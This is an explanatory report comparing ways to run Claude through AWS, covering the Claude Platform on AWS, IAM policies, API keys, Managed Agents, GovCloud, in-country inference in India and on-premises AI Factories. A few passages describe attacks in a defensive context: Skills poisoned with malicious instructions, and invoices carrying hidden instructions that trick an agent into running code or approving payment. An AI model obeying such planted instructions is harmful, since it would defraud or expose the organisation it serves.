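That risk remains. At the start of November, InfoQ reported in *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) that Jassy said AWS had largely sold out of large blocks of committed capacity through 2027 and had already allocated part of 2028. He said AWS was reserving some capacity for Bedrock and for customers who rent computers without a long commitment. Engineers discussing his remarks said they were already struggling to rent ordinary AWS servers on demand and described similar problems at other cloud companies.

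## Claude Platform on AWS, run by Anthropic

The Claude Platform on AWS has a separate pool of computing capacity from Bedrock and from Anthropic's direct service. Anthropic tells customers that they can run work on more than one of these services and switch if one fails. A company that keeps reaching its Bedrock quota can therefore send requests to the Claude Platform on AWS instead. The pools for these two services could still run short at once, because Anthropic rents machines from AWS too.

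### Signing up

An administrator signs up in the AWS Console, the website where customers manage their AWS accounts. AWS sets up the Marketplace subscription in the background, which takes a few minutes, then sends the administrator to a form on Anthropic's site. Completing the form creates an organisation, Anthropic's name for a customer account with its own workspaces and limits.

This organisation is always new. If the insurer's programmers already buy Claude directly from Anthropic, they cannot convert their existing organisation, and its keys, workspaces and settings do not carry over. But both organisations can run side by side, so the insurer can move one program at a time. Each program needs a new address, new credentials and a workspace ID, while the format of requests and answers stays the same.

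Moving a program from Bedrock takes more work because its developers must also change the model names and the Anthropic software library that sends the requests. If the program uses the Converse format, they must rewrite the requests as well.

The Claude Platform on AWS relies on identity tokens that AWS accounts cannot issue by default, so an administrator has to turn on "outbound web identity federation" once for each account. In July 2026, Anthropic called forgetting this step the most common setup error. Bedrock does not need the setting, so even experienced Bedrock users can miss it.

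### Workspaces and permissions

A workspace is a compartment within the organisation, with its own files, batches and Agent Skills. Anthropic reports usage and cost by workspace. The insurer could create one for customers' letters and another for its programmers' experiments.

IAM treats each workspace as a resource, like a database, so administrators can name it in their policies. On Anthropic's direct service, an administrator adds people to a workspace as members. AWS's *Feature support* explains that the Claude Platform on AWS has no member list, and people and programs get access only through IAM policies. A company can therefore approve access to workspaces through the process it already uses for its databases.

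In outline, a policy for the insurer's letter-summarising program would look like this:

| Effect | Action | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | aws-external-anthropic:CreateInference | The letters workspace |
| Allow | sts:GetWebIdentityToken | Identity tokens for Anthropic |
| Allow | sts:TagGetWebIdentityToken | All resources |

The first row lets the program send requests to Claude, but only in that workspace. The other two let AWS confirm the program's identity. Anthropic's *IAM actions for Claude Platform on AWS* gives a minimal policy for this purpose that omits them, although Anthropic's main guide requires both. A program with only the minimal policy would get an error naming the missing permission.

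AWS also provides five ready-made policies, which apply to every workspace. Even the narrowest one for running inference lets its holder download any stored file and read agents' saved memories. The insurer would be safer writing its own policy for a program that only summarises letters.

Custom policies can also cover more actions than intended. AWS warns that a rule covering every action ending in "File" also covers CreateUserProfile, because "Profile" ends in "file" and IAM ignores capital letters.

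### How a request reaches Anthropic

The insurer's program sends each letter to a regional endpoint that belongs to AWS. For a workspace in Frankfurt, the address is aws-external-anthropic.eu-central-1.api.aws, and no other region's address works. The service launched in 17 regions, but by July Anthropic was listing every AWS commercial region.

An AWS gateway at this address checks the program's credentials and permissions. It then gets a signed identity token from AWS's Security Token Service and forwards it to Anthropic. The token identifies the caller without revealing the insurer's AWS password or secret key. Anthropic runs the model and returns the summary. The letter passes through AWS on the way, which is probably why AWS asks customers in its service terms to authorise the transfer.

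Some of the questions Classmethod had in April now have answers. Customers can use PrivateLink here too, so they can reach the gateway without sending requests over the public internet. Anthropic sets customers' request limits. Both companies provide support, and each response to a request includes two reference numbers, one for AWS and one for Anthropic. If a request fails, the insurer may first have to work out which company to ask.

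AWS's terms also let the two companies share information about a customer's use of the service. AWS can discontinue the service at any time and promises notice only "where practicable". ConductAtlas recorded that these terms were added on 11 May, the day the service launched. A company that builds an important product on the service may want to negotiate a contract with firmer promises.

### Signatures and API keys

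Programs can identify themselves in two ways. AWS and Anthropic treat Signature Version 4 (SigV4) as the main one. The program signs each request with a secret key and sends the signature but not the key. Someone who intercepts the request cannot work out the key from it. A program running on AWS can automatically get temporary credentials for signing from its role.

The other way is to send an API key, a string that works much like a password. This is simpler, and some tools accept only API keys, but anyone who copies the key can use it. Customers create keys for this service in the AWS Console. Keys from Bedrock or Anthropic's direct service do not work, according to AWS's *Authentication*.

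Long-term API keys last a year by default, according to Sonrai Security's *3 Prerequisites to Adopting Claude Platform on AWS*. A program can instead use its AWS credentials to create a short-term key, which expires within 12 hours.

| | SigV4 | Short-term API key | Long-term API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program sends | A signature for that request | The key | The key |
| How long the credential lasts | As long as the AWS credentials behind it | Up to 12 hours | A year by default |
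| Where it fits | Programs with AWS credentials | Tools that accept only a key | Local tests and simple scripts |

A short-term key limits the damage from a leak, but Anthropic's software library does not renew it. Developers of a job that runs overnight must write code to replace the key before it expires. SigV4 is usually easier if the program already has AWS credentials.

### What choosing a region fixes

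Picking Frankfurt for a workspace determines the address the insurer's programs call and the region AWS uses for the related permissions, logs and billing. If the insurer encrypts stored content with its own key, that key must also be in Frankfurt.

The inference_geo setting, not this choice, controls where Claude processes the letter. It defaults to "global". Setting it to "us" keeps inference in the United States and costs 10% more.

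An American company can make "us" the only permitted value for a whole workspace, so that a programmer cannot send data abroad by forgetting the setting. In May, AWS listed this control as missing, but Anthropic had added it by July. At that point, using the setting with older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 returned an error. A company still using those models should test them before promising customers that their data stays in the country.

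### Features at launch and since

The service launched with many tools that Bedrock lacks. With code execution, for example, Claude can write a program to add up the claims in a spreadsheet and run it on an isolated machine that Anthropic provides. With Agent Skills, it can produce Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Customers could also store files to reuse across requests, submit requests in large batches and use Anthropic's managed agents.

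Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* provide a way to check the promise of same-day features that Anthropic made at launch:

| Addition in 2026 | Direct Claude API | Claude Platform on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Managed agents that use the customer's own machines | 19 May | 29 May |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 June |
| Scheduled runs for managed agents | 9 June | 14 October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 22 September |
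| Message threads | 2 November | 2 November |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 9 November |

Anthropic has kept its promise for these three models. It also released message threads on both services at once. Threads let a program send only the new part of a long conversation because Anthropic stores the rest for a short time. But customers on AWS waited four months for scheduled agents. By November, Anthropic said more accurately in its documentation that new features "typically" arrive on the same day.

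The service still offers much wider access to models than Bedrock. Anthropic lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as available, whereas AWS restricts access to all three on Bedrock.

### What the direct service still has

In mid-November, the service still lacked several features of the direct Claude API:

- OAuth, a way to sign in through a browser and give a program limited access without handing it a password or key
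- fast mode, which on Fable 5.2 produces output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price
- MCP tunnels, which connect Claude to tools inside a company's private network
- endpoints that accept requests in OpenAI's format
- Anthropic's interfaces for managing members, invitations and API keys.

The last gap follows from the design, because customers manage people and keys through AWS. The lack of fast mode is harder to explain. Anthropic launched a similar service on Google Cloud on 22 October and offered fast mode for Opus 5.5 there from the first day. Google handles logins and billing for that service, so using another company's logins does not seem to rule out fast mode.

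Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, works with the service, but it has no dedicated workspace with automatic rate limits and no separate analytics. Managers have to use the general usage figures to see how much their programmers use it.

A team that switches Claude Code from Bedrock also needs to turn off the old Bedrock setting. If it is still on, Claude Code ignores the new setting and keeps using Bedrock. Anthropic recommends running "/status" to check which service is active. It also advises teams to specify an exact model version, so that a new release does not move everyone to it at once.

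### Limits on use and spending

A new organisation begins in the Start tier, the first of three. Each tier limits the rate of requests and caps monthly spending. A company that already buys Claude directly also starts in this tier, because its organisation on AWS is new.

In July, customers could move up a tier only by asking Anthropic. Now they also move up automatically as they build a history of paid invoices. That may be too slow for a company moving a large program. A company that reaches its cap gets errors until the first day of the next month unless Anthropic raises its tier, so it would be wise to agree on higher limits before the move.

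Customers can also set lower spending limits for the organisation or for one workspace. They could not do this in July, when Anthropic told them to rely on AWS's billing controls. Anthropic measures spending at list prices, so a company with a 20% discount and a $1,000 limit would reach the limit and have to stop when its actual bill was about $800. Spending can also take about two hours to register, so a faulty program that spends $500 an hour could exceed the limit by about $1,000, which the customer would have to pay.

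### What CloudTrail records

AWS calls the actions that CloudTrail records by default "management events" and the optional, paid ones "data events".

| Recorded by default | Recorded only if turned on |
|---|---|
| Creating, changing or archiving a workspace | Sending a request to a model |
| Registering or disabling an encryption key | Submitting a batch |
| Changing the vaults that hold agents' credentials | Uploading, reading or deleting a file |
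| Changing webhooks, which send automatic notices to other software | Changing an Agent Skill, an agent or its memory |

With only the default log, the insurer would not be able to see who sent a request or who rewrote the instructions in a Skill. Anthropic recommends keeping 30 days of logs here too, which in practice means turning on data events.

In May, AWS warned that CloudTrail does not record actions taken in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for managing the service, and told customers to use the Console's own logs. Anthropic's November guide says the Console's pages for files, Skills and agents go through the AWS gateway, where IAM applies, while the usage and cost pages bypass it. A security team can make a few test changes in the Console to see which ones CloudTrail records.

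A Console session can last up to 12 hours, even if the AWS login behind it expires sooner. If an employee opens the Console at 9 a.m. and loses access to AWS at noon, the session could stay open until 9 p.m. AWS advises customers to grant permission to open the Console only to people who need it.

### Compliance and data terms

AWS warns that its SOC, ISO and HIPAA programmes do not cover the Claude Platform on AWS. SOC reports and ISO certificates give customers an outside auditor's assessment of a company's controls, and HIPAA is the US law that protects health information.

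AWS refers customers to the Trust Center, where Anthropic publishes its compliance documents. Customers should check that each certificate covers the Claude Platform on AWS and not only Anthropic's direct service. For example, Anthropic's programme for customers that handle health information under HIPAA excludes the Claude Platform on AWS. An American hospital cannot rely on either company's HIPAA arrangements for this service, and both companies direct such customers to Bedrock.

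Anthropic's data terms are the same as for its direct service. Customers have to ask for zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts and answers. A company moving from Bedrock could easily overlook this, because AWS does not store prompts and answers there for most Claude models. In its July guide, Anthropic told customers to confirm that zero data retention was in place before moving any work that depended on it.

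Zero retention does not normally cover Claude Fable, which has the same 30-day rule here as on Bedrock. On this service Anthropic holds the data, whereas on Bedrock AWS does. A bank that accepts the rule on Bedrock because its data stays with AWS would have to reconsider whether to accept it here.

Some tools need to store data to work. For workspaces that handle sensitive material, Anthropic provides a policy that blocks file uploads and large batches but still allows single requests. The insurer could apply it to the letters workspace but not to the programmers' workspace.

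### Advice from security researchers

Because Claude Platform on AWS uses AWS logins, stolen AWS credentials can also give an attacker access to Claude. Sonrai Security, which sells software for managing cloud permissions, says an attacker could add malicious instructions to a Skill that a customer's agents use, or add a harmful software package to an agent's environment so that it runs automatically during installation. Neither change would appear in CloudTrail by default.

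The risk is greatest at companies with many old or excessive permissions. Sonrai Security found that about 92% of cloud users and programs with sensitive permissions had not used them in the past 90 days. Sonrai has a commercial interest in that figure, but the problem is real. An administrator account with full permissions in AWS can also do everything in Claude, even if its owner has never used Claude.

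Sonrai recommends protecting important workspaces with a service control policy, a rule that applies across a company's AWS accounts and overrides even their administrators' permissions. The insurer could use one to limit the letters workspace to a few named people and programs.

Sonrai also advises companies to stop using long-term API keys. When someone creates one in the AWS Console, AWS automatically creates an IAM user as well, and an attacker could use it to keep access. By default, the key allows almost any action in every workspace. Anthropic's Claude Code guide calls it a "workspace API key", which makes it sound much more limited.

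A company can block the creation of these keys, but Sonrai's main rule for doing so also blocks long-term Bedrock keys. A company with programs that still need long-term Bedrock keys can use another Sonrai rule, which rejects long-term keys only when someone tries to use them with the Claude Platform on AWS. Short-term keys still work.

Finally, Sonrai recommends turning on data events in CloudTrail. These records reveal suspicious changes and show which permissions each person or program uses, so the company can remove the rest.

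## Claude Managed Agents on both services

Claude can summarise a letter in one request, but processing an invoice takes several, because Claude has to read the file, find the matching record in a database, compare the two and update the record. An agent is an AI system that works through a task like this, choosing its own next step.

A language model can't open a file or search a database by itself. It can only output a request to use a tool. Other software, called the harness, runs the tool, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step. The harness also keeps the history of the task, since the model retains nothing from earlier requests.

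Companies can write their own harness or buy Anthropic's, which is called Claude Managed Agents. It determines when to call tools, what to include in each request and how to recover from errors, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*. Customers of the Claude Platform on AWS have had it since the launch in May 2026. Bedrock customers got a preview in December.

### One invoice, step by step

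Suppose a garage sends the insurer a PDF invoice for a $1,240 car repair. A managed agent could process it like this:

1. The insurer's program starts a session and tells the agent that an invoice has arrived.
2. The harness sends Claude this message, the agent's instructions and a list of tools.
3. Claude asks to read the PDF. The harness has the tool run and sends Claude the text.
4. Claude asks for the claim record, which shows that the insurer approved only $1,140.
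5. Claude asks to mark the invoice for review, and a tool updates the database.
6. Claude reports the $100 difference, and the session waits for the next message.

The built-in tools can run commands, edit files, search the web and retrieve web pages, as Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains. Agents can also use outside tools through MCP.

Any code the agent writes runs in a sandbox, an isolated machine. The harness, session history and stored passwords stay outside it. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) calls this separating the brain from the hands. If a malicious invoice tricks the agent into running harmful code, that code cannot simply read the passwords from the harness.

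### The version on the Claude Platform on AWS

Anthropic runs the harness here, and customers control access to it through IAM. The insurer would set up five kinds of object for its invoice agent:

| Object | What it contains for the invoice agent | IAM action for changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The choice of model, the instructions and the tools | UpdateAgent |
| Environment | Settings for where the code runs | UpdateEnvironment |
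| Session | One run and its full history | UpdateSession |
| Credential vault | The login for the claims database | UpdateVault |
| Memory store | Notes for later runs, such as how a garage lists tax | UpdateMemoryStore |

The insurer can give the program that starts each run the CreateSession and UpdateSession permissions, but not UpdateAgent or UpdateVault. The program could then send invoices to the agent but not rewrite the agent's instructions or replace its database login. Even someone with permission to view a vault can't read the passwords in it, because Anthropic makes password fields write-only.

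A policy can name only workspaces as resources, even though AWS calls these objects "first-class IAM resources". An administrator can let an employee edit the agents in a workspace, but cannot limit that permission to one agent. If the insurer also has an agent that handles staff salaries, it should keep that agent in a separate workspace.

These policies control who can run or change the agent, but the login in the vault determines what the agent can do to the claims database. The insurer should use a login that can change an invoice's status but not a garage's bank details.

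The agent sees its memory as files, which it reads and edits with the same tools it uses for other files. Several agents can share a memory store with different levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. For example, the invoice agent could have read-only access to a store of company-wide payment rules.

### The six-hour rule

A session on the Claude Platform on AWS can run for up to six hours without a message from the user before it has to authenticate again. Anthropic's direct service has no such limit.

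In May, AWS warned that a session would end if the customer didn't refresh its credentials in time. Anthropic now says the session waits instead, and any new user message lets it continue. The insurer's program can send that message automatically if it still has valid credentials and permission to update the session.

This matters most for large jobs. If the insurer gives the agent 3,000 invoices in one message and the work takes nine hours, the session will stop two-thirds of the way through and wait. If the program instead sends the invoices in batches of 200, the session should never reach the limit, because each batch arrives as a new message.

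The rule also has a security benefit. If the insurer removes the program's permissions, a session already running should not be able to continue indefinitely.

### Running the code on the customer's machines

Anthropic's sandbox is a poor fit for a database on a private network. The Claude Platform on AWS lacks MCP tunnels, so any MCP server an agent uses must be on the public internet. The insurer would have to put an MCP server in front of its claims database and expose that server to the internet, which its security team may refuse to allow.

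The insurer could instead run the sandbox itself. A program called a worker then collects tasks from a queue at Anthropic, runs the tools on the insurer's machines and sends back the results. The worker only makes outgoing connections, so the insurer doesn't have to open its network to incoming ones. The insurer can also run the sandbox in its own AWS account, using AWS Lambda MicroVMs, which are small isolated machines that AWS rents out.

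Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* makes clear that the results still go to Anthropic. Claude needs the text of both an invoice and a claim to compare them. The PDF can stay on the insurer's machine, but the amounts, names and claim numbers that the agent reads from it are sent to Anthropic.

Sessions in a customer's own sandbox also cannot use memory stores on this service, although they can on Anthropic's direct service. The insurer has to put the PDFs on the machine, because Anthropic rejects these sessions if they try to attach files. If the worker's credentials are on the same machine, the insurer also has to keep them where the agent's commands can't read them.

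### The version on Bedrock

AWS opened the preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock on 1 December 2026. The next day, AWS and Anthropic announced it along with another service that runs Claude in customers' own data centres. Anthropic built the harness for Managed Agents on Bedrock, and AWS operates the service.

oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026) summarises AWS's launch notice. The agent's tools and code run in the customer's own AWS account. Its inputs and outputs stay within AWS, which encrypts stored data. The terms are the same as for Anthropic's other models on Bedrock, so a Bedrock customer should not need a new agreement with Anthropic.

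Customers use IAM to set access for each agent and each session, which is more precise than setting it for a whole workspace. The insurer could then separate its invoice and salary agents without creating a workspace for each. CloudTrail and CloudWatch record what the agents do.

oaoage is a Japanese news site that uses Claude to write its articles, so its summary deserves some caution. But 杨 (2026), in *AWS 联合 Anthropic 推出 Claude Managed Agents*, also reports that data stays in AWS and that the preview covers 14 regions in North and South America, Europe and Asia Pacific. The Claude Platform on AWS covers more.

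Anthropic's overview lists "all models" for managed agents on Bedrock. This probably means the harness works with any Claude model, not that every customer can use them all. The insurer should check which models its account can use before it designs an agent around one.

It is harder to tell which features the preview includes. Anthropic's overview describes web search, MCP connections and scheduled runs for managed agents in general, but does not list them by service. The harness may provide some tools that Bedrock otherwise lacks, but customers will need to test each one to be sure.

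Other details were also unclear in the first days of the preview:

- whether sessions have a time limit like the six-hour rule
- how long AWS keeps session histories and which of its staff can read them
- where customers store passwords for databases and other systems
- whether AWS's HIPAA arrangements for Bedrock cover the preview.

Anthropic says that managed agents are not eligible for its own HIPAA programme and does not mention an exception for Bedrock. Since AWS handles the data on Bedrock, its rules should determine eligibility there, but an American hospital needs AWS to confirm this in writing.

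### Where the invoice data goes

The table below compares the three arrangements for the insurer's agent:

| Item | Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic's sandbox | Claude Platform on AWS, insurer's sandbox | Bedrock preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original PDF | Anthropic | The insurer's machine | AWS |
| Text that Claude reads | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| Code that the agent runs | Anthropic's sandbox | The insurer's machine | The insurer's AWS account |
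| Database login | Anthropic's vault | The insurer's machine | Within AWS, details unclear |
| Session history | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| Notes for later runs | Anthropic's memory store | Memory stores unavailable | Unclear |

The database stays with the insurer in every case, but each claim record the agent reads becomes part of the session history. After the agent processes a few thousand invoices on the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic could hold a partial copy of the claims database, even if the insurer never uploaded it.

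Anthropic keeps these histories until the customer deletes them. Zero data retention does not cover managed agents that Anthropic hosts, because the service needs the history to resume a session. The insurer could delete each session once it has paid the garage, but would have to delete any uploaded PDF separately.

On Bedrock, the same records stay with AWS, which may already hold the claims database. This is an advantage for an insurer that has approved AWS, but not Anthropic, to handle its customers' data. The data can still leave AWS if the insurer gives the agent an outside tool. For example, if the agent checks a garage's address on a mapping company's website, that company receives the address.

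*AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) calls the preview a more secure way to use agents. That is fair with regard to where the data goes, but the preview does not make the agent any better at spotting a fraudulent invoice. A PDF with hidden instructions to approve payment could fool Claude on either service, so the insurer would still want a person to approve large payments.

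### What each version costs

When Anthropic launched managed agents, it charged the normal token prices plus $0.08 for each hour a session was actively running, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows*. On Bedrock, AWS does not charge extra for the harness. Customers pay for the tokens and the AWS resources the agent uses, such as the machine that runs its code.

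Suppose the insurer's agent takes two hours to process 200 invoices with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each invoice uses 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The input count is high because the harness resends much of the history at every step.

| Part of the bill | Cost at Anthropic's prices |
|---|---|
| 4 million input tokens | $8.00 |
| 200,000 output tokens | $2.00 |
| Two hours of active running | $0.16 |
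| Total | $10.16 |

The hourly charge is less than 2% of this bill. Keeping inference in the United States would add $1.00 to the token cost, over six times the hourly charge. An agent running continuously for 30 days would add only $57.60 in hourly charges. The insurer would save more by caching the repeated text than by choosing a service without the hourly charge.

### How much the preview changes

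Until December, the lack of managed agents on Bedrock was a strong reason to choose the Claude Platform on AWS. A company that wanted to keep its data with AWS had to build and maintain its own harness, or join a private beta that Anthropic opened on 12 November. In that beta, customers run the whole Managed Agents service themselves, including its server and database, and can send model requests to Bedrock. This gives them the most control, but they also have to fix the service when it breaks.

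The preview removes most of that reason, because the insurer can now use Anthropic's harness without sending customers' records to Anthropic or running the service itself. If it planned to use the Claude Platform on AWS only for the invoice agent, it should try the Bedrock preview first.

The Claude Platform on AWS still has the clearer feature list. By November, Anthropic had added two features that the platform lacked in May: multi-agent sessions, in which one agent can give work to others, and webhooks, which could notify the insurer's software when a run has finished. Bedrock customers don't yet know how quickly AWS will add new agent features. Anthropic's record on AWS is mixed, since customers there waited four months for scheduled runs.

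Outside managed agents, the Claude Platform on AWS still has features that Bedrock lacks, because the preview does not add Anthropic's batch processing or web search, for example, to Bedrock's ordinary interface.

Anthropic lists managed agents as beta on every service that offers them, so neither version is a finished product. The insurer could begin by giving the agent copies of already paid invoices and access to a test database, then compare the agent's decisions with those of its staff.

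## Claude for government, in-country and on-premises use

Even the Bedrock version of managed agents sends its data to an ordinary AWS region, which some organisations cannot allow. A company that designs parts for military aircraft has to keep its drawings away from foreign nationals. An Indian bank may have to process its customers' records in India, and other organisations must keep some data in their own buildings. By December 2026, AWS and Anthropic had launched or promised a version of Claude for each of these needs.

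| | AWS GovCloud (US) | Inference in India | AWS AI Factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | US agencies and defence contractors | Indian banks, insurers and public agencies | Large organisations with their own data centres |
| Where Claude runs | Isolated AWS regions in the US | AWS regions in India | The customer's data centre |
| Who operates the machines | AWS, using US citizens | AWS | AWS |
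| Claude models | Opus, Sonnet and Fable, plus Mythos for approved security teams | Unclear | Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, plus Fable in some countries |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Available | Promised in August, launch unconfirmed | Available since 2 December |

Government, in-country and on-premises deployments all use Bedrock, probably because AWS can run Claude on Bedrock without Anthropic. AWS can put its own copy of the model in an isolated region or a customer's building and choose who maintains it. The Claude Platform on AWS would send prompts to Anthropic, and the United States is the only country to which it can restrict inference. It also falls outside AWS's compliance programmes, which would rule it out for many government buyers.

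### Claude in AWS GovCloud

AWS GovCloud (US) has two regions, US-West and US-East, that AWS keeps separate from its commercial regions. Many GovCloud customers have to follow the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of military goods and the technical data behind them. Letting a foreign national read a controlled drawing can count as an export, even inside the United States. A defence contractor's programmer therefore can't paste missile software into a service whose foreign engineers might see it.

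Government buyers also look for two kinds of approval. FedRAMP is the US government's security review for cloud services, and Class D, formerly called High, is its strictest level. The Defense Department has its own impact levels, and levels 4 and 5 (IL4 and IL5) cover sensitive but unclassified information. Claude on Bedrock has had both since AWS's *Accelerating government innovation* announced them for Claude and Meta's Llama models, but the approvals vary by Claude model.

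| Model | Reached GovCloud in 2026 | Approvals or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | FedRAMP Class D, IL4 and IL5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Extra data retention and safety review |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | FedRAMP Class D |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | FedRAMP Class D |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 30 November | Approved security teams only |

송 (2026) reports the approvals for Sonnet and Opus in *AWS GovCloud서 클로드 코드 쓴다…오푸스·소넷 5.5로 ITAR 업무 길 열려*, an October summary of AWS's guidance. At that time, a contractor who needed IL5 would have had to use the older Sonnet 5 instead of the two newer models. AWS tells customers to check each model's current status, since approvals can come months after a release.

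Bedrock's usual data terms apply in GovCloud, according to 송. Fable's retention and review rules also apply there, as AWS (2026) noted when it added Fable 5.1. A contractor that wants to use Fable should confirm that anyone reviewing its requests would have permission to see its controlled data.

### Claude Code under export controls

On 5 October, AWS published a guide to using Claude Code in GovCloud with Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. AWS's *Supercharge regulated workloads with Claude Code and Amazon Bedrock* had already described the same arrangement with Sonnet 4.5, a much weaker model.

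To set up Claude Code, the programmer starts it, selects Amazon Bedrock in the login menu, chooses a GovCloud region and pins the model version. Claude Code then reads files and runs commands on the programmer's computer and sends Bedrock the text that Claude needs.

GovCloud protects only that last part. If the programmer connects Claude Code to an outside tool, such as a public bug tracker, controlled code could leave through that tool. The contractor still has to decide which tools Claude Code may use and who may sit at the computer. AWS warns that its approach may not suit every organisation or compliance programme.

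The bedrock-runtime endpoint works in both GovCloud regions, but in July the bedrock-mantle endpoint worked only in US-West, according to AWSInsider's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 Becomes Available in AWS GovCloud* (2026). Only bedrock-runtime can log the full text of requests, so a contractor that may have to show an auditor what its programmers sent to Claude should use that endpoint.

### Claude Mythos for security teams

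Claude Mythos is Anthropic's most advanced model for cybersecurity. It can search a large codebase for weaknesses, including minor ones that an attacker could combine into a serious break-in. Because the same ability would help attackers, Anthropic limits access to the model. AWS says the most important aim of the safeguards on such models is to keep deep vulnerability research away from adversaries.

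Since 30 November, US public-sector security teams have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. An account owner or administrator applies on the team's behalf. Approved teams can also use Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 for cyber defence. GovCloud is the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on ITAR work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

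Anthropic's evidence for the model's value comes from an earlier, limited programme. Some of the organisations in it reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services to the government, said that one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight systems, with code in 138 repositories, in twelve days, and estimated that a larger team would otherwise have needed several months. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result, and neither the vulnerability count nor Booz Allen's review comes from GovCloud.

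Finding flaws this quickly also shifts the work to checking and repairing them. If Mythos finds 500 possible flaws and an agency's staff can check 20 a day, they will need five working weeks to check them all. The agency would then have to repair the real ones without interrupting benefit payments or emergency services. Mythos can draft the repairs, but a person still has to test them.

Claude also has competition in GovCloud, where, according to an AWS newsletter, models from OpenAI and Nvidia have FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approval on Bedrock.

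### Inference in India

On 3 August 2026, Anthropic said that Bedrock would start running Claude inference inside India "in coming weeks", according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Claude AI In-Country Inference To India via Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The offer was for organisations that must keep data in India, particularly banks, insurers and public agencies. Anthropic added that many of the most useful partnerships it could form, such as those with state governments and public health programmes, involve personal data that can't leave the country.

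Indian customers could already call Claude through the AWS regions in Mumbai and Hyderabad. But AWS's *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock with Global cross-Region* described access through global routing, so a request sent to Mumbai might be processed in another country. This would not suit a bank whose regulator wants the processing done in India.

It is unclear whether the Indian service has started. NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible* wrote in its summary that Anthropic "launches" in-country inference, but the statement it quoted said "in the coming weeks". Anthropic does not list India among the routing options for Claude on Bedrock. Four months after the promise, an Indian bank should treat the service as unavailable until AWS confirms that it has started.

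AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) announced on 18 August that India-only inference was available for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, about two weeks after Anthropic's promise. AWS sends each request to Mumbai or Hyderabad, depending on which has capacity.

India-only routing for Claude would probably work much like the OpenAI version. AWS's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* explains that a customer selects India-only routing by using a model name that begins with "in.", and that CloudTrail then records the region that handled each request. If a similar Claude name appears, the bank could send a few harmless test requests and check the log before it uses any customer records.

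AWS would run the model and handle the data, as it does elsewhere on Bedrock. By default AWS does not store prompts and answers for GPT-5.6, but it keeps anything its automated checks flag as possible abuse. The bank should ask whether the same applies to the Claude model it wants, and where AWS would keep the flagged text.

Keeping inference in India would not guarantee legal compliance either. eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* notes that AWS's announcement does not establish compliance with India's data-protection or industry rules. A bank could process a loan application entirely in Mumbai and still break the law by using the applicant's data without permission.

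### Claude in a customer's own data centre

AWS (2025) launched AI Factories in December 2025 to put its AI machines inside customers' data centres. Claude joined the service on 2 December 2026, and Amazon said it was the first time Claude models had been available on-premises. The companies and their customer divide the work as follows:

- The customer supplies the space, power and cooling, and decides which AWS accounts may use the machines.
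- AWS installs the chips, storage and networking, and its own staff operate them.
- Anthropic supplies the models and sets security requirements for AWS to meet.

The customer reaches Claude through the same Bedrock interfaces as in an AWS region. Wheatley lists Claude Code, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's tool for office work) and the Claude chatbot among the supported applications.

This could let the German hospital keep its patient records in Germany during inference. One hospital would probably not need its own AI cluster, but AWS lets a "trusted community" share an AI Factory, so a group of hospitals could pay for one together. They would have to negotiate the price with AWS, which has no public price list. AWS estimated in its FAQ, before Claude joined the service, that installation takes about three to six months after the data centre is ready.

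An AI Factory still connects to a "parent" AWS region, and customers manage it through the normal AWS Console. AWS says inference stays inside the AI Factory unless the customer chooses to connect services in that region, such as Amazon S3 storage.

The hospitals could make that choice by accident. Bedrock customers who log the full text of requests normally send the logs to S3 or CloudWatch. If those logs go to the parent region, the pat

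ients' details in them leave the building. The hospitals should decide where to store the logs before anyone turns logging on.

### What Zero Operator Access means

Amazon says that AI Factories provide "Zero Operator Access", meaning that the people who maintain the machines should have no technical way to read what customers send to the model. This is a stronger promise than a rule against looking, which an employee could break.

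The design has two layers, Nitro and Mantle. Nitro is AWS's own hardware and software for isolating its servers. AWS says Nitro has no mechanism for AWS staff to log in to a server or read its memory. Mantle is Bedrock's inference engine. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says AWS left out the usual remote login tools and lets Mantle run only software updates with a valid signature.

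AWS wrote that description of Bedrock in general, before it offered Claude on customers' sites. The AI Factories FAQ says that AI Factories use Bedrock's "distributed inference engine", and AWS (2026) describes Mantle in almost the same words, so the protections probably apply to AI Factories too.

Amazon also credits Nitro v7, a new generation of the hardware. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that when AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, introduced it on 1 December, he talked mostly about speed, including four times the network bandwidth of the previous version. AI Factories had been on sale for a year by then, so customers with older machines should ask whether those machines can run Claude or need replacing first.

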